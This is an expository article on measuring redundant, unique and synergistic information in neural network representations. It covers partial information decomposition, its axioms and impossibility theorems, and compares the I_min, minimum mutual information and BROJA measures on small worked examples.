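# Measuring redundant information in neural network representations

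## What it means for parts of a network to carry the same information

Redundant information is information that an observer can get from any one of several parts of a system on its own. The idea comes from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Neuroscientists have long used it to study how groups of brain cells encode a stimulus. It also applies to artificial neural networks, which pass an input, such as a picture, through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number called its activation. Suppose that the activation of either of two neurons is enough to decide whether the picture shows a dog. We can then ask whether the two neurons hold the same information, and how much information they share. The same questions apply to two layers, or to two models that different people trained on different data.

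There has been a standard way to measure how much information something carries since Shannon, but there is still no standard way to determine whether two parts of a network carry the same information. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches to distinguishing repeated information from complementary information, and find no consensus on which is best. Most of the difficulties already appear in systems of two or three coin flips.

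Interpretability researchers care about redundancy because a concept that turns up in many places is less likely to be a quirk of one training run, and a different mind, perhaps a human one, may use it too. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that findings about such a concept may also carry over from one model to another. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the link with human concepts. The study broke down the representations of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions each and scored how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Human raters could not interpret 78% of the least recurrent dimensions, compared with 4% of the most recurrent. However, the score compares patterns of image loadings and does not measure information, and the recurrent dimensions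 mattered no more to a model's own similarity structure than the idiosyncratic ones. The theory of natural latents goes further and makes redundancy part of the definition of a concept.

### Activations as random variables

A trained network with fixed weights is usually deterministic, so the same picture always yields the same activations. But if we draw a picture X at random from some collection, the activations are random too, because they are functions of X. The activations of any chosen part of the network then form a random variable T, called a representation. The part may be a neuron or a layer, or in a language model an attention head (a component that moves information between words) or a token position (the place of one word or word fragment in the text).

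Every number that follows therefore depends on the collection of inputs as well as on the network. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) gives an extreme example from neuroscience. If human vision were tested with far-infrared images, the responses would carry almost no information about the stimulus. Similarly, even a perfect dog detector has zero information about the presence of dogs in a collection that contains only cats, because there is no uncertainty about whether a dog is present.

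### Entropy, mutual information and their relatives

Let Y be 1 if the picture shows a dog and 0 if it does not, and let half the pictures show dogs. The entropy of Y measures how uncertain an observer is before seeing anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here it equals 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. If every picture showed a dog, it would be 0 bits, and if only a quarter did, it would be 0.811 bits.

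Conditional entropy, H(Y|T), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after the observer has seen T. If Y is whether a picture shows a dog, and half the pictures do, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A neuron that fires for every dog and nothing else reduces this to 0 bits, while one that fires on half the pictures, with no relation to dogs, leaves it at 1 bit.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning T:

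I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

The dog neuron has 1 bit of mutual information with Y, and the unrelated neuron has none. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing Y reduces uncertainty about T by as much as knowing T reduces uncertainty about Y. When T is a function of the input X, knowing X leaves no uncertainty about T, so I(X;T) = H(T). *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) relies on this identity in networks whose hidden neurons output only 0 or 1. The paper uses such networks because I(X;T) is infinite in an ordinary deterministic network with real-valued activations and continuous inputs. The examples below use discrete variables for the same reason.

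Conditional mutual information is what one variable adds for an observer who already knows another:

I(T1;Y|T2) = H(Y|T2) − H(Y|T1,T2)

If two neurons both fire exactly when the input is a dog, each carries 1 bit of information about Y, but the second adds 0 bits once the observer has read the first.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

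D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes when we assume q but p is true. If a coin always lands heads, assuming it is fair wastes 1 bit per toss. Mutual information is the divergence of two variables' actual joint distribution from the one they would have if they were independent. For the dog neuron and the label, the two matching pairs each have probability 1/2, but would have probability 1/4 under independence. The ratio is 2 for both pairs, and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

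Last comes the data processing inequality. If T2 depends on X only through T1, as a later layer depends on the picture only through an earlier one, then

I(X;T2) ≤ I(X;T1)

A layer that swaps 0 and 1 preserves the dog bit, but a layer that outputs 0 for every picture destroys it, and no later layer can recover it. Estimates sometimes violate the inequality, even though the true quantities cannot. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) mentions earlier measurements on VGG16, an image classifier, in which the inequality held at all but one layer. Since each layer of VGG16 takes its whole input from the layer before, the exception must be a measurement error.

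The dog label is connected to the network only through the picture, so the inequality implies that the raw pixels hold at least as much information about the label as any layer does, and that early layers hold at least as much as late ones. This may look perverse because much of what a classifier does is put the answer in a form that is easy to extract. Mutual information doesn't measure that ease. It counts whatever some decoder could extract, however complex the decoder.

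### Equal amounts, different content

Two perfect dog neurons carry the same bit because Y has only one bit. When a target has more than one bit, two neurons can carry equal amounts of information about it without carrying the same information. Wibral and colleagues imagine three visual neurons and four equally likely stimuli, which we can describe as a blank screen, a short bar on the left, a short bar on the right, and a long bar across both places. Neurons 1 and 2 respond to anything on the left, and neuron 3 responds to anything on the right. Each neuron has 1 bit about which stimulus is on the screen. Neurons 1 and 2 together still have 1 bit, while neurons 1 and 3 together have 2. More generally, Griffith and Koch (2012) state in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* that an equal amount of information about a target is neither necessary nor sufficient for some of that information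 to be identical.

Unlike redundant information, synergistic information is available only from several sources taken together. Liardi and colleagues give the example of two letters, one with an encrypted message and the other with the instructions for decrypting it. The recipient learns nothing about the message from either letter alone but can read all of it with both. Riedl and Rosas (2026) note in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that redundant information makes a system robust, whereas the failure of a single component can disrupt synergistic information.

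Three small distributions serve as test cases throughout this field. In each, the sources X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, so every row of the table has probability 1/4. The distributions differ only in the target Y.

| X1 | X2 | Y: exclusive-or (XOR) | Y: AND | Y: two-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 01 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

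XOR is 1 when the inputs differ. It behaves like the encrypted letter, because Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when you know only one input. AND is 1 only when both inputs are 1. In the two-bit copy, the target is the pair of sources, as with neurons 1 and 3 above.

### Interaction information

An obvious way to detect repetition is to add up what the sources have separately and subtract what they have jointly:

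I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I(X1,X2;Y)

This is interaction information, though authors disagree about its sign. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011) explain in *Multivariate information measures* that the original definition has the opposite sign to the version above, which is also called co-information. With the sign used here, a positive value points to redundancy.

The formula measures redundancy minus synergy. Redundant information appears in both of the first two terms and once in the joint term, so subtracting the joint term leaves one copy. Unique information, which only one source supplies, appears in one of the first two terms and in the joint term, so it cancels. Synergistic information appears only in the joint term, so it is subtracted. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced this way of dividing information, called partial information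 decomposition.

If Y is the AND of two independent fair bits, X1 and X2, it is 1 a quarter of the time, so H(Y) = 0.811 bits. The two inputs together determine Y, so the joint term I(X1,X2;Y) is also 0.811. Y is always 0 when X1 is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when X1 is 1, so knowing X1 leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, and I(X1;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311. I(X2;Y) is the same by symmetry. Subtracting the joint term from the sum of the two individual terms gives 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.811 = −0.189 bits.

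| Distribution | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate (X1 = X2 = Y, a fair bit) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | −0.189 |
| Two-bit copy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Duplicate and XOR combined | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The formula gives the expected results for the duplicate and XOR. For AND, it determines only that synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits, not how large either is.

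No formula built from the three mutual informations alone can separate the last two rows, because all three values are the same in both. One row is the combined case, which Griffith and Koch built by putting the duplicate and XOR together. Each source holds one shared bit and one private bit, and the target holds the shared bit and the XOR of the two private bits. This system has one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, so the difference between them is zero. The difference is also zero for the two-bit copy, but on the most natural reading that system has neither redundancy nor synergy, because each source supplies its own half of the target. That reading is disputed, and Williams and Beer's own measure assigns the two-bit copy one bit of each.

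Interaction information is even harder to interpret with more than two sources. Its definition extends to more variables by conditioning on one further variable at a time. Williams and Beer tried it on a purely synergistic system, where the target is 1 when an odd number of the three sources are 1, and a purely redundant one, where all three sources are copies of the target. Interaction information is 1 bit in both systems, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

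### Sharing with a target and without one

"These two neurons share information" can mean that they both have information about something else, such as dogs, or just that they have information in common. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, distinguish mutual information, which two variables share with each other, from redundant information, which they share about the outcome of a third. Two variables can have either kind without the other.

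Timme and colleagues give the simplest example of two sources that share information with each other but not about the target. X1 and X2 are the same fair coin flip, and the target Y is always 0. The sources have 1 bit in common but no information about Y, redundant or otherwise. Similarly, two neurons in a vision model could both respond only to a picture's brightness. They would then share no information about dogs if brightness were independent of whether the picture contained a dog.

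AND is the converse case. Its inputs X1 and X2 are independent, so I(X1;X2) = 0, but by Griffith and Koch's measure they have positive redundant information about the output Y. A 0 on either input guarantees that Y is 0, so the overlap comes from the way Y depends on the inputs.

The amount of redundancy depends on which variable is the target, even when the variables stay the same. Williams and Beer consider a variable S with three equally likely values, 0, 1 and 2, and two binary variables: R1 signals whether S is 2, and R2 signals whether S is 1. With S as the target, their measure gives R1 and R2 about 0.585 bits of redundancy and 0.333 bits of synergy, a difference of 0.252 bits. If R1 is the target instead, with S and R2 as the sources, there is no synergy, because S alone determines R1. The difference between redundancy and synergy is the size of the interaction information, which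 is the same whichever variable is the target, so the redundancy must fall to 0.252 bits.

Without a target, two separately trained models can share a large amount of information even if they have learned nothing in common. Suppose that each model maps different pictures to different activations, so that one could in principle reconstruct the picture from either. Then each model's activations determine the other's, and the two share the entire entropy of the picture, including the lighting and the camera noise. This would hold even if one of the models had random weights. A researcher who asks whether both models represent dogs has specified what the shared information should be about. Someone who wants to discover which concepts the models share has no such target to begin with, and measuring the total overlap will not identify one.

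## Splitting information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Interaction information gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy. The partial information decomposition (PID) of Williams and Beer separates the two by splitting the total information that the sources provide about the target into parts called atoms. The framework specifies what the atoms must add up to but not how to measure them. Williams and Beer proposed their own measure, which others soon criticized. Researchers looking for a better one have since proved that no measure can have all the desired properties.

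### Three equations in four unknowns

Two sources give four atoms: the redundant information R, the unique information U1 and U2 of each source, and the synergistic information S. Whatever X1 reveals about Y is either available from X2 as well or not, so it is the sum of R and U1. The same goes for X2, and the two sources together supply all four atoms:

I(X1;Y) = R + U1

I(X2;Y) = R + U2

I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

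The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, which follow from the joint distribution. That leaves three equations in four unknowns, so one more number settles everything. If we know R, then

U1 = I(X1;Y) − R

U2 = I(X2;Y) − R

S = I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y) + R

If we know U1 or U2 instead, we can get R from one of the first two lines, and if we know S, we can get it from the last line. Defining any one atom therefore defines the other three.

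The table below shows how much freedom this leaves for the small test distributions. Its last column gives the values of R for which no atom is negative.

| Distribution | Unique (each source) | Synergistic | Possible R, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 1 − R | R − 1 | 1 |
| XOR | −R | 1 + R | 0 |
| AND | 0.311 − R | 0.189 + R | 0 to 0.311 |
| Two-bit copy | 1 − R | R | 0 to 1 |

The duplicate and XOR each have only one possible decomposition if atoms can't be negative. For the two-bit copy, anything from no redundancy to complete redundancy fits the equations.

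### The axioms

Williams and Beer chose redundancy as the atom to define. Let A1, …, Ak be groups of sources, where a group may be one source or several that the observer reads together. Red(A1, …, Ak → Y) stands for the information about Y that every one of these groups supplies. Williams and Beer's approach rests on three axioms, which Harder and colleagues set out as follows:

- Symmetry: the order of the groups makes no difference, so Red(A1, A2 → Y) = Red(A2, A1 → Y).
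- Self-redundancy: a single group shares with itself everything it has, so Red(A1 → Y) = I(A1;Y).
- Monotonicity: adding a group cannot increase what all the groups share, so Red(A1, …, Ak, Ak+1 → Y) ≤ Red(A1, …, Ak → Y). The two sides are equal if the new group contains one of the old ones, because it then has everything the old one has.

It follows that redundancy is never negative and never exceeds the information in any one group. But the axioms don't guarantee that the other atoms are non-negative. With two sources, a measure could satisfy all three axioms and still assign zero redundancy to every pair of distinct sources. For the duplicate, such a measure would assign 1 bit of unique information to each source and −1 bit to synergy. Non-negative atoms are therefore a separate requirement, called local positivity. *On extractable shared information* (2017) notes that the axioms place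 only crude bounds on the atoms.

### Three or more sources

With three sources, the same information can be both redundant and synergistic. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, X3 is their XOR, and the target Y is a copy of X3. An observer can read Y from X3 or compute it from X1 and X2 together, but cannot get it from X1 or X2 alone. The bit is redundant because X3 and the pair (X1, X2) each provide it, and synergistic because the pair provides it only jointly. Williams and Beer write this atom as {3}{12}.

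Every atom has a label of this kind, which lists the smallest groups of sources that supply the information. No group in a label contains another, because the larger one would add nothing. Three sources allow 18 labels:

| Label | Atoms of this type | Where the information is available |
|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | 1 | Any source alone |
| {1}{2} | 3 | Source 1 alone or source 2 alone, but not source 3 alone |
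| {3}{12} | 3 | Source 3 alone, or sources 1 and 2 together |
| {1} | 3 | Source 1 alone, but not sources 2 and 3 even together |
| {12}{13}{23} | 1 | Any two sources together, but no source alone |
| {12}{13} | 3 | Source 1 together with either of the others |
| {12} | 3 | Only sources 1 and 2 together |
| {123} | 1 | Only all three together |

Williams and Beer arrange the labels in an order, the redundancy lattice. One label is below another if every group in the higher label contains some group in the lower one. {1}{2}{3} is at the bottom and {123} at the top, while {3}{12} is below both {3} and {12}. The redundancy of a collection of groups α is the sum of its own atom, Π(α), and all the atoms below it:

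Red(α → Y) = Σ Π(β), over all β at or below α

So we can find each atom by working up from the bottom and subtracting the atoms below it. The atom {1}{2}, for example, is what sources 1 and 2 share, minus what all three share. To get {3}{12}, we take the redundancy between source 3 and the pair of sources 1 and 2, then subtract the atoms {1}{3}, {2}{3} and {1}{2}{3}.

With three sources, one extra number is no longer enough, because there are seven mutual informations, one for each group of sources, but 18 unknown atoms. The number of atoms rises from 4 for two sources and 18 for three to 166 for four, 7,579 for five and 7,828,352 for six. For eight sources, Williams and Beer put it above 5 × 10²². A full decomposition is infeasible even for a small layer of neurons, so researchers compute selected atoms or summaries instead.

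### Williams and Beer's measure

Two sources can carry equal amounts of information about a target on average while being informative about different outcomes. Williams and Beer's measure, I_min, therefore compares the sources one outcome at a time. It uses specific information, which is how much a group A raises the log-probability of the outcome y, averaged over the readings of A that occur with y:

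I(Y=y;A) = Σ p(a|y) log₂ [p(y|a)/p(y)]

For each outcome, I_min takes the group that supplies the least, and then averages over outcomes:

I_min(A1, …, Ak → Y) = Σ p(y) minᵢ I(Y=y;Aᵢ)

The measure satisfies the three axioms, and Williams and Beer proved that it never produces a negative atom, however many sources there are.

I_min gives a problematic result for the two-bit copy. Suppose both source bits are 0, so that Y is 00. This outcome has a probability of 1/4. Learning that X1 is 0 raises the probability to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit, and so does learning that X2 is 0. The smaller of the two gains is therefore 1 bit. The same is true for the other three outcomes, so I_min assigns the sources 1 bit of redundancy. The equations then give no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

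Harder and colleagues object that the two observers have learned different things. The first has ruled out 10 and 11, and the second has ruled out 01 and 11, so each knows one half of the target and nothing about the other. I_min counts this as redundancy because it compares only how much each source raises the probability of the true outcome, and the two amounts are equal. This would be a serious fault for someone looking for concepts that two neurons share. Suppose one neuron detected dogs and another detected whether the picture was taken indoors, and the two features were independent and each present in half the pictures. I_min would assign one bit of redundancy about the pair of features.

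### The identity axiom

Harder and colleagues proposed a further axiom to exclude this result. If the target is simply a copy of the two sources, their redundancy should equal their mutual information:

Red(X1, X2 → (X1,X2)) = I(X1;X2)

The two bits in the two-bit copy are independent, so their redundancy is zero under the axiom and each source has 1 bit of unique information. A weaker version of the axiom, independent identity, applies only when the sources are independent.

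The axiom has the odd consequence that two sources can share information about an output but share none about a larger target that includes it. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) illustrate this with the AND function in *Reconsidering unique information*. Their measure gives the two inputs 0.311 bits of redundancy about the output, but if we add the inputs to the target, the axiom reduces the redundancy to zero.

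One can also reject the intuition behind the identity axiom. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Information*, relate the problem to what several agents know in common, an idea from game theory. When both bits of the two-bit copy are 0, each observer knows that at least one bit is 0. This shared knowledge excludes the outcome 11 and raises the probability of the true outcome from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 0.415 bits. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, note that a later measure built on this idea assigns exactly that much redundancy to the two-bit copy. So a measure can violate the identity axiom without treating equal amounts of information as the same information.

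### Three bits that do not fit into two

Rauh and colleagues proved that once there are three sources, no decomposition can satisfy both the identity axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every atom non-negative. In their proof, the sources X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, the source X3 is their XOR, and the target consists of all three.

Matthias and colleagues later showed that the contradiction needs less than the original theorem assumed. Besides the equations that tie the atoms to mutual information, it requires only three premises: non-negative atoms, independent identity, and re-encoding invariance. The last of these means that relabelling the outcomes of a variable must not change the atoms. The argument then runs as follows:

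1. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the target contains only 2 bits of information. Each source supplies 1 bit of it.
2. The target is therefore a relabelling of the pair (X1,X2). By re-encoding invariance, X1 and X2 have the same redundancy about the target as about that pair.
3. X1 and X2 are independent, so by independent identity this redundancy is zero. The same is true of X1 and X3, and of X2 and X3.
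4. If no two sources overlap, their three separate bits must fit into a total of 2 bits. They can do so only if some atom is negative.

The proof by Rauh and colleagues shows which atom is negative. Each source's bit is also available from the other two sources together, so the atoms {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12} contain 1 bit each. All three are below {12}{13}{23} in the lattice, and the atoms at and below that node cannot total more than 2 bits. The atom {12}{13}{23} must therefore be −1 bit or less.

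The conflict arises with three or more sources, but not with two. The BROJA measure, named after its authors' initials, satisfies all three premises for two sources. A researcher who compares neurons two at a time can therefore have both non-negative atoms and the identity axiom, but cannot guarantee both when the decomposition includes a third neuron.

### A conflict with only two sources

Matthias and colleagues also found a contradiction that doesn't involve the identity axiom and already appears with two sources. It concerns the chain rule, which lets us measure information about a two-part target in stages. For ordinary mutual information, we can take what a source reveals about the first part and add what it reveals about the second part once the first is known. The corresponding rule for redundancy is

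Red(X1, X2 → (Y1,Y2)) = Red(X1, X2 → Y1) + Red(X1, X2 → Y2 | Y1)

Matthias and colleagues proved that no measure can satisfy this rule, have non-negative atoms and be invariant under re-encoding. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, let Z be their XOR, and let the target consist of X1 and Z.

The two sources share no information about X1, because source X2 has none. Once X1 is known, source X1 provides no further information about Z, so the sources share none of the remaining information either. The total redundancy is therefore 0.

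If we start with Z instead, the redundancy in the first stage is 0, because neither source alone has any information about Z. Once Z is known, each source determines the other, so either one is enough to determine X1. The second stage therefore contributes 1 bit, and the total is 1 bit.

The two calculations differ only in the order of the target's parts, so re-encoding invariance requires their answers to agree. The example is equivalent to the two-bit copy, since X1 and Z together determine X1 and X2, and vice versa. One order yields the answer that Harder and colleagues' measure gives for that system, and the other yields the answer that I_min gives.

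Any two of the three properties are compatible. I_min and BROJA, for instance, keep non-negativity and re-encoding invariance but break the chain rule.

### Can the atoms determine the total?

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, argue that the problems with three or more sources come from the lattice itself, and that no choice of axioms will fix them. They construct two systems of nine bits, arranged in three groups of three, where the third bit in each group is the XOR of the other two. Each source holds one bit from every group. The target consists of one bit from each group, each from a different source.

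In the first system the groups are independent, so the target contains 3 bits. In the second, one of the target bits is the XOR of the other two, so the target contains 2. In both systems, each target bit is available from one source alone or from the other two together. Lyu and colleagues therefore assign both systems the same atoms, with 1 bit each in {1}{23}, {2}{13} and {3}{12}. If the atoms are the same but the totals differ, no formula can recover the total from the atoms.

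They present this result as independent of any axioms, but it depends on their rule for assigning each target bit to an atom according to where an observer can find it. A measure that obeys Williams and Beer's equations must give the two systems different atoms, because the atoms have to add up to 3 bits in one and 2 in the other. The example does show that such a measure cannot also follow the plain reading of the labels, because in the second system it has to account for a relation between the target bits that none of the labels describes.

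### What to give up

One reply is to allow negative atoms. An observation can mislead by making the true outcome look less likely, and Matthias and colleagues describe how shared knowledge can do this. When both inputs to XOR are 0, the output is also 0. Two observers who each see one input both know that at least one input is 0. Three equally likely input pairs meet that condition, and only one gives an output of 0. The shared knowledge therefore lowers the probability of the true output from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is −0.585 bits.

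That interpretation is coherent, but it gives the two inputs to XOR non-zero redundancy about the output, even though neither input has any information about the output by itself. Matthias and colleagues prove that any measure satisfying both the chain rule and re-encoding invariance must violate one of two very modest requirements. The first is that a source with no information about the target shares none, and the second is that two sources which each determine the target share all of the information about it. Allowing negative atoms does not by itself remove this two-source contradiction.

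Another option is to drop the identity axiom, which removes the three-source contradiction. Atoms can then stay non-negative for any number of sources, as they do with I_min. Matthias and colleagues think the axiom should not be a universal requirement, because it concerns one special case and does not extend any basic property of mutual information. But anyone who drops it still has to explain why independent sources should share redundant information in the two-bit copy, and there is no good explanation for this under I_min. Dropping the axiom also doesn't resolve the two-source contradiction, because the proof doesn't use it.

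The chain rule is easier to give up if a measure has a clear practical meaning without it, as BROJA does in terms of decisions. Re-encoding invariance is the hardest to give up. Our uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, for example, should not depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Matthias and colleagues constructed a measure that violates re-encoding invariance but keeps the other two properties. In the example with X1 and Z, it gives 2 bits of unique information when the target lists X1 first, and 1 bit of redundancy plus 1 bit of synergy when the target lists Z first.

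A more radical reply is to abandon the lattice, or at least the requirement that its atoms sum to the total information. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, argue that the lattice counts the same synergy several times. In the three-source XOR system, each bit is the XOR of the other two, so one relation among three variables appears as three separate atoms. They define unique and synergistic information for the whole system without computing every atom. When the target consists of the three sources themselves, their 2026 paper keeps part of the lattice and subtracts one of the repeated atoms, which reduces the XOR system's total from 3 bits to the correct 2.

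Matthias and colleagues object that if the parts don't add up to the mutual information, they are no longer a decomposition of it. If the redundant and unique information in a source don't add up to what the source reveals, at least one of them is misnamed. Leaving the lattice doesn't guarantee non-negative values either. The 2025 paper starts from a formula for two sources that satisfies all the axioms the paper lists, but none of them requires synergy to be non-negative. If X1 and X2 are the same noisy copy of a fair bit Y, wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives a synergy of −0.21 bits and assigns each source 0.21 bits of unique information, although the sources are identical.

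Riedl and Rosas conclude that no measure is best everywhere, and that researchers should choose one to suit their problem and data. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which rule out measures that have all the desired properties for every discrete distribution. A measure could still have them all on a narrower class, and Matthias and colleagues leave open whether one restricted to continuous variables could. A measure may also be useful when its interpretation is in doubt. They cite networks whose neurons learn by optimising PID quantities, such as redundancy, and which perform well on several kinds of task.

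When a redundancy measure is used as a training objective, success at the task may be enough to justify the choice. Choosing a measure by its purpose is harder when the aim is to find out whether two neurons represent the same concept, because the measures differ on what counts as the same. Someone who wants the dog neuron and the indoor neuron to have nothing in common has good reason to require independent identity. With three or more neurons, this requirement means accepting either negative atoms or atoms that do not sum to the total information.

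## Rival definitions of redundancy, computed on the same examples

Suppose that half the pictures in a collection show dogs. One neuron fires for half of the dogs and for nothing else. Another fires for every dog and for half of the other pictures. Each neuron provides 0.311 bits of information about whether a picture shows a dog, but the main measures of redundancy give five different values, from 0 to 0.311 bits, for how much of this information the neurons share. The values differ because the measures define shared information differently.

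### Minimum mutual information

The simplest definition takes the smaller of the two amounts:

R = min[I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y)]

Minimum mutual information defines redundancy as the amount of information the less informative source provides about the target. Each AND input provides 0.311 bits about the output, so that is the redundancy. Neither XOR input alone provides any, so the redundancy is 0. The cautious and eager neurons provide equal amounts, so the measure counts them as fully redundant.

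Adam Barrett introduced the measure in 2015 for Gaussian (bell-curve) variables. Kolchinsky (2026), in *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order*, describes Barrett's main result, that a broad class of redundancy measures reduces to the minimum when there are two sources and the target is a single number. This happens because Gaussian sources can differ only in how precisely they reveal a single number. Adding noise to the more precise source gives the equivalent of the less precise one, so the more precise source provides all the information that the other does. According to Liardi and colleagues, this agreement between measures made Barrett's measure very popular.

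Riedl and Rosas note that outside the Gaussian setting the minimum can still serve as an upper bound on every measure that satisfies Williams and Beer's axioms. So if one neuron has almost no information about a label, its redundancy with any other neuron must be low under all of these measures.

When used as an estimate of redundancy rather than a bound, minimum mutual information has the same fault as I_min. It assigns 1 bit of redundancy to the two-bit copy, and so treats the dog neuron and the unrelated indoor neuron as fully redundant. Even if the measure was meant only for one-dimensional targets, the cautious and eager neurons show that the same problem can arise with a single yes-or-no question. The cautious neuron fires only when there is a dog, and the eager neuron is silent only when there isn't one. Each neuron can therefore provide a certainty that the other can't, yet minimum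 mutual information assigns no unique information to either.

Any overestimate of redundancy inflates synergy by the same amount, because the equations for two sources add R to the synergy. This affects one of the tests of emergence that Riedl and Rosas describe, which looks for synergy with the present states of two parts of a system as sources and their joint future state as the target. Two parts that never interact and keep their own random bits form a two-bit copy, and minimum mutual information would give them 1 bit of synergy. In a study of groups of language-model agents, Riedl checked the results with a second measure, I_min, but it overestimates redundancy in the same way. The study's control for autocorrelation, the tendency of each part to resemble its own past, is a more relevant safeguard.

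### BROJA: an advantage in some decision

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from the idea that unique information must be useful for something. They imagine an agent who reads one source, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action and on Y. X1 has unique information relative to X2 if, in at least one such decision problem, an agent who reads X1 can expect a higher reward than one who reads X2.

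For example, suppose that saying "dog" earns 1 point if there is a dog and loses 10 if there isn't, while staying silent earns nothing. An agent with the cautious neuron speaks only when the neuron fires, which happens for a quarter of the pictures, so it expects 0.25 points per picture. When the eager neuron fires, there is a one-in-three chance that the picture shows no dog, so an agent with that neuron does best to always stay silent and earns nothing. If the bet is on saying "no dog" instead, the eager neuron has the advantage. Each neuron therefore has unique information.

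We don't have to check every possible bet. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, explain a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1953. X2 is at least as good as X1 in every decision problem if and only if someone who reads only X2 can imitate X1 by adding a random step:

p(x1|y) = Σ λ(x1|x2) p(x2|y), summing over x2

Here λ is the probability of reporting x1 after reading x2, and it must not depend on y. If we flip one in eight of its readings at random, a neuron that identifies dogs correctly 90% of the time behaves like one that is right 80% of the time, so the better neuron is higher in Blackwell's ordering. The ordering is partial because neither the cautious neuron nor the eager one is above the other.

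The ordering determines when unique information is zero, but not how large it is otherwise. To get a number, Bertschinger and colleagues add an assumption. Whether a source wins a given bet depends only on how that source relates to the target, so they require the amount of unique information to depend only on the two source–target pairs, (X1,Y) and (X2,Y). Their measure, usually called BROJA, is

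U1 = min I_Q(X1;Y|X2)

where Q ranges over all joint distributions that have the same source–target pairs as the real one. The redundancy is then I(X1;Y) − U1. The formula makes sense because I(X1;Y|X2) is the sum of X1's unique information and the synergy. If we rearrange the joint distribution without changing either pair, the unique information must stay the same, so only the synergy can change. The minimum is the value that remains when we have removed as much synergy as possible.

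In the AND example, X1 and X2 are independent. But we can make them equal without disturbing either pair:

| X1 | X2 | Y | Real probability | Rearranged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In both versions, X1 = 0 occurs with Y = 0 half the time, and X1 = 1 occurs with each value of Y a quarter of the time. The same is true of X2. After the rearrangement, X1 adds no information about Y once we know X2, so the unique information is 0, the redundancy is 0.311 bits and the synergy is 0.5 bits.

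The two-bit copy allows no such rearrangement, because the target fixes both sources. Each source keeps 1 bit of unique information, and the redundancy is 0. The cautious and eager neurons allow none either, because the eager neuron always fires for a dog and the cautious neuron never fires for any other picture. An observer who reads both neurons is uncertain only when the eager neuron fires alone. This happens half the time, and a dog is then as likely as not, so the neurons jointly have 0.5 bits of information. Each has 0.5 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.123 of its 0.311 bits are redundant.

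Liardi and colleagues report the criticism that BROJA overestimates redundancy by inflating the correlation between sources. In the AND table, for example, the calculation replaces independent inputs with identical ones. The same issue arises with neurons. Two neurons might each identify dogs correctly 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, reading both adds nothing to reading one, but if their mistakes are independent, reading both raises the information from 0.531 to 0.742 bits. BROJA gives a redundancy of 0.531 bits in both cases and assigns the extra 0.211 bits to synergy. One could object that each neuron provides independent evidence, which sounds more like unique information than synergy.

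Bertschinger and colleagues reasonably reply that neither neuron has an advantage of its own, because neither beats the other in any decision, and that only someone who reads both neurons gets the extra information. They also prove that BROJA gives the smallest redundancy of any continuous, non-negative decomposition in which unique information depends only on the source–target pairs. Critics who want a smaller value for AND must therefore give up one of these conditions. The natural choice is the assumption about pairs, which some critics do reject. Liardi and colleagues describe a later argument that this assumption fails in a broader game-theoretic setting.

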